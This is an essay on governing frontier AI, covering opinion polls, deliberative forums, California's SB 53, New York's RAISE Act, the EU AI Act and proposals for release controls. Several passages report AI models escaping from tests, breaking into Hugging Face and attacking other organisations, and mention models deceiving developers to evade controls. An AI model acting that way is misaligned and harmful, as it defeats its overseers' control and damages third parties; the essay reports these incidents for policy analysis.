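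Americans are much less sure who should be in charge instead. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first, although 61% chose some part of government. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of people in a Pew survey had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to do more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, 65% of the 1,330 people surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

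CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans want companies and government to share the job of governing AI. They also want AI development to slow down, and want the United States to develop it faster than China. Those last two wishes may conflict, but a poll can record both without asking people to choose between them. It also can't show what people would think after hearing opposing arguments, and widespread fear of AI doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people AI might harm.

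### Asking people after they have thought about it

Deliberative forums try to fix some of this. Organisers choose a small group, often at random so that it resembles the population. They give its members balanced information and time to argue, then ask what they think. A citizens' assembly is usually a longer version that a government sets up to advise it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment in which about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a model, and compared the resulting model with one trained on a constitution its staff had written.

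The two documents overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the model trained on the other document. So using ordinary people's rules didn't make the model worse, which answers one version of Brennan's worry. But Anthropic's researchers decided how to merge and reword the statements, and the company had no duty to use them. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

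In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said at the outset that the results weren't meant to be binding. Some teams found that opinions often changed, even from day to day, and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. One project had 500 Americans discuss which values should guide a chatbot's advice on divisive subjects such as abortion. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman report that 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen as the wisest. That is encouraging for Estlund, who wants procedures that people can accept when they lose.

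In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched it. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others for its own reasons.

Meta has gone further with deliberation. In 2023 it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots in small groups and questioned experts. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. In 2025 the lab organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Cohere. In a shared forum, no single company can pick all the questions, but each still decides what to do with the answers.

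These trials were all about how AI products should behave. None let the participants decide how fast a company should train its next model or how large a risk of disaster it may run, the questions that the perfect company's directors settled in a week. Advice to wait two years would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to listen than advice about how its chatbot should behave.

Governments have more experience with citizens' forums that influence policy. Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion, and they recommended allowing abortion. The government put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to lift the ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". He rejected some and his government weakened others, and the members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how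 it had treated their work. For a forum drawn by lot to have power, someone has to be obliged to act on what it decides, or at least to put it to a vote.

Most government forums on AI have been closer to France's. In 2024, for example, Belgium chose 60 citizens by lot to spend three weekends discussing AI, and their conclusions were advisory.

In March 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss online scams, many of which used AI to fake celebrities' endorsements. It chose 447 volunteers who resembled the population, and they met online in groups of about ten. They wanted platforms such as Facebook to verify who was paying for advertisements, and to share victims' losses if they failed to. In July the legislature passed a law that did much of this.

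The process took about four months, which is fast enough to matter even in AI. The subject was narrow and hardly anyone defends scams, so a forum on the pace of AI development would be much harder. But the legislature made the result law, so the platforms had to comply.

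## What laws add, and where governments fall short

Even if no single company can make frontier AI safe, and companies acting together have trouble punishing a member that cheats, the state should step in only if real governments, with the staff and politicians they have, would do better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized other economists for comparing real markets with ideal governments and then preferring the governments, which he called the "nirvana approach". Comparing OpenAI's record with an imaginary regulator that is always expert, quick and honest would be the same mistake.

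### What only a law can do

A law binds even companies that never agreed to it. Amodei welcomed the White House accord, but argues that a single company can endanger the public by going back on its voluntary commitments. A law can also impose penalties, force companies to disclose information they would rather hide, and give someone the power to stop a dangerous model.

In the two-company race, when each company stood to lose 100 in a disaster, it gained 15 by rushing, whatever its rival did. A fine of more than 15 for rushing would therefore make care the better choice for both. If inspectors noticed only half of the rushed releases, the fine would have to be more than 30. A court could collect it before any disaster, while the company still had money to pay.

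A rich company may decide that a fine is worth paying, but blocking a release takes away the customers it was rushing to win. However, the regulator then has the difficult job of telling a rushed model from a careful one. A mistake could keep safe, useful models from people or give dangerous ones official approval.

Compulsory disclosure requires much less of a regulator. The law already made chemical plants report their emissions, so King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't working, and no official had to judge the plants first.

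### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, which the database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer's revenue was above $500 million the year before, it must:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.
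2. Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outsiders took part.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

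The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report such dangers if their job includes managing them. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to break its promises, but the company can still rewrite them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine, and the law gives nobody the power to block a release.

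The computing threshold may also become outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today could be built with 10^26 next year and would no longer exceed the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

The law's biggest gap became obvious within months. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a death, an injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer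 to get around its controls, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The legislature had narrowed the law on this point. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the changes limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. As a result, a company may not have to report a near miss, even though regulators can learn as much from one as from a disaster. The changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal models confidential.

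Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI changed its position after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. This requirement would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the law had missed.

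California's main legal action over the break-in relies on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

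If Bonta wins, the remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. This is some evidence for Zuckerberg's view that existing liability gives companies a reason to be careful. But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment gave it the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, but the final version left out outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

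New York's main innovation is a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the authority to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This authority may allow the office to respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will help pay for the oversight.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

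A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that, for signers, the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, and has promised them "increased trust". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers.

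Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules. According to the Commission, the office can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

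| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, if their models are in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | The AI Office, for general-purpose models |
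| Action by early December 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI, under other laws | None, as it is not yet in force | Formal requests for information |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum. Even that would be too small to end the two-company race. If the race's prize of 100 stands for $100 billion, a fine would have to exceed $15 billion to make being careful the better choice. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market is therefore a stronger deterrent than its fines.

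The AI Office has used its powers cautiously so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg.

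Any such case will have to settle whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office could act after an escape but do little to prevent one.

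### Who may stop a release

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would close several of these gaps. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they release a model, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally. They must disclose serious incidents.
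2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
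5. Safety standards must rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that doesn't meet them.

He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

A law governing model releases could have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but Amodei's first two principles would have covered the prototype from the start of its training.

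Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each model halves the time it takes to build the next one, from six months to three, then to six weeks and so on. The intervals add up to no more than a year, so in principle a company could build any number of generations in that time. A 75-day wait after each model would limit it to about five a year. Anthropic's own 14-day trial would allow up to 26.

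The wait applies only to much more capable models, so a company could try to avoid it by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. A regulator would have to measure the total gain since the last wait, using tests that keep becoming too easy for AI models.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the first three would constrain companies enough. Companies already test their models, and he can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. That is a fair criticism of rules about paperwork, but it applies less to the waiting period, because an embedded evaluator could check when a company started to use a model.

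Pielemeier and colleagues show that the other leading companies want a weaker regulator. OpenAI would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, the government's main tester, but doesn't say whether the center could stop a release. Google's proposal for a body called FARO would give no official a general power to block releases.

Meta rejects review before release. It proposes instead to give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials could then learn of a danger months earlier than they would by testing the finished model. But under Meta's plan, the company would still decide what to do if officials found something alarming.

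Anthropic came to this position gradually. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that safety advocates, including his company, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because little else seemed politically possible. By then he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. He thought President Trump's new executive order on AI should go further and make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on 10 June. Two days later, the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

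### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Trump's order had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly did not require licenses. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

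Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need a licence in practice, whatever the order's wording. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

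The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a new law. The government took the models off the market at once and allowed them back after 19 days. But it used a power designed to control exports, which is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

Because the administration has kept the framework secret, outsiders can't judge whether it used this power well. The withdrawal may have protected many people from two dangerous models, or customers may have lost 19 days of useful service for nothing. Companies also can't learn from the case what would make the next model acceptable.

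The secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect, though it doesn't show that officials were punishing Anthropic or favouring its rivals. Suppose a government blocks two of ten new models, both from companies that have criticised the president. Unless it publishes its tests, outsiders can't check whether those two models did worst, so they can't tell an honest decision from a political one.

Opponents of regulation can reasonably cite the events of June 2026 as an example of arbitrary power. But those events are also a reason to pass a proper law, because they showed that the government already had the power to stop a release. A law could require officials to publish their criteria and give reasons within a fixed time, and it could let the company appeal to a court, while still keeping the details of a security flaw secret.

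### Jade Leung's case for letting companies lead

In a 2018 talk, the governance researcher Jade Leung argued that AI companies were better placed than states to lead the early stages of AI governance. She said laws treat technology as if it stood still, and officials who don't understand it tend either to clamp down out of fear or to act too late. Companies see new developments as they happen and already work across borders.

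She thought companies would restrain themselves even if they weren't kind, because bad regulation is expensive and public anger drives away customers and staff. Her examples include companies that make DNA to order, most of which were screening customers for malicious intent a couple of years before it became US policy.

Her point about speed holds up well for legislation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. At METR's November 2026 estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon of AI agents would double five times in those 18 months. The EU began enforcing its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models two years after passing the Act.

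The evidence on expertise is more mixed. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office to monitor the whole industry (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). That autumn, Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. But Britain's AI Security Institute has built some of the best cyber tests available and has found bad behaviour in models before their release, so a government can acquire this expertise if it is willing to pay. The Commission is also building its own test environments so it doesn't have to rely on companies' word (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

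Leung's account of companies' motives has matched events less well. Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, as she would have expected. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause as the disadvantages of keeping it grew, and three of the largest companies lobbied against a law whose highest fine was $1 million. OpenAI's later support for a stronger SB 53 fits her theory that public pressure can change a company's interests, though here an accident created the pressure.

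She also limited her claim to companies leading. She said that companies were not enough, that only governments could pass laws, and that outside groups were often needed to check whether companies complied. Her argument therefore supports letting companies propose standards and revise them quickly, but it doesn't support the idea that each company can govern itself.

Politics can weaken a regulator even when it has enough experts. California and New York both cut their fines by at least 90% and left out mandatory outside audits. In December 2025, Trump signed an order discouraging state regulation of AI, although Congress had passed no federal law to replace it. Wiener, who wrote California's law, accused the administration of protecting the companies that support it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).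 He was defending that law and running for Congress, so he isn't neutral, but a government that removes rules without replacing them leaves companies to set their own.

These failings affect some tasks more than others. A slow legislature can still pass a lasting requirement to report incidents, and a regulator with few experts can check whether a company waited 60 days. Judging whether a particular model is safe takes much more skill and gives officials more room for favouritism. Governments are better prepared to require disclosure than to approve releases. A law that gives them both jobs should provide the staff and appeals process needed for approvals.

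### Where one country's law ends

California can fine a company and the EU can bar a model from its market, but neither can control what a developer in another country does with a model it never sells in either place. Trump has used this to argue for lighter rules, because he fears China could catch up if American companies slow down.

How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on how far ahead American companies are. Haigh estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best. If Chinese developers were the same distance behind, one 90-day wait would use up at most half to three-quarters of the lead. It would probably use much less, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait. But repeated waits would add up, so a country that imposed them alone would eventually have to give up either the waits or its lead.

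Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead over China so that American companies have time to be careful. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese users from reaching data centres elsewhere. This might give the companies more time, but it also makes cooperation harder, because the *Global Times* has already called his plan an attempt to contain China.

Chinese officials seem to have some of the same worries. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and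 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't policy, but it weakens the claim that China would never take the danger seriously.

Amodei notes that the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is a small practical step. Anthropic has suggested a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Under SALT, each side could check the other's missile silos by satellite. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a new one, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside.

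The United Nations can help countries agree on the facts. All 193 member states backed the creation of its Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers published their first assessment in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) explains that the panel provides evidence and that a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI, is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. She compares this with the UN's aviation agency, founded in 1944, whose common rules helped make flying much safer.

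Aviation standards were easier to enforce in one respect, because countries can refuse landing permission to foreign planes that don't meet them. An AI model can be downloaded across borders, and a dangerous one can do harm in a country that never allowed it in. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can force a government to act, though an agreed way of measuring risk would make it easier to check compliance with any later treaty.

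On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, a political agreement on AI that Britain would promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could reach nearly every frontier company if G20 members agreed to it.

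Getting Trump and Xi to accept independent checks will be much harder than getting them to endorse human control, which both could support without changing anything. Britain has a respected testing institute to offer, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). So Britain will be asking other governments to accept checks that it hasn't yet made compulsory for companies at home.
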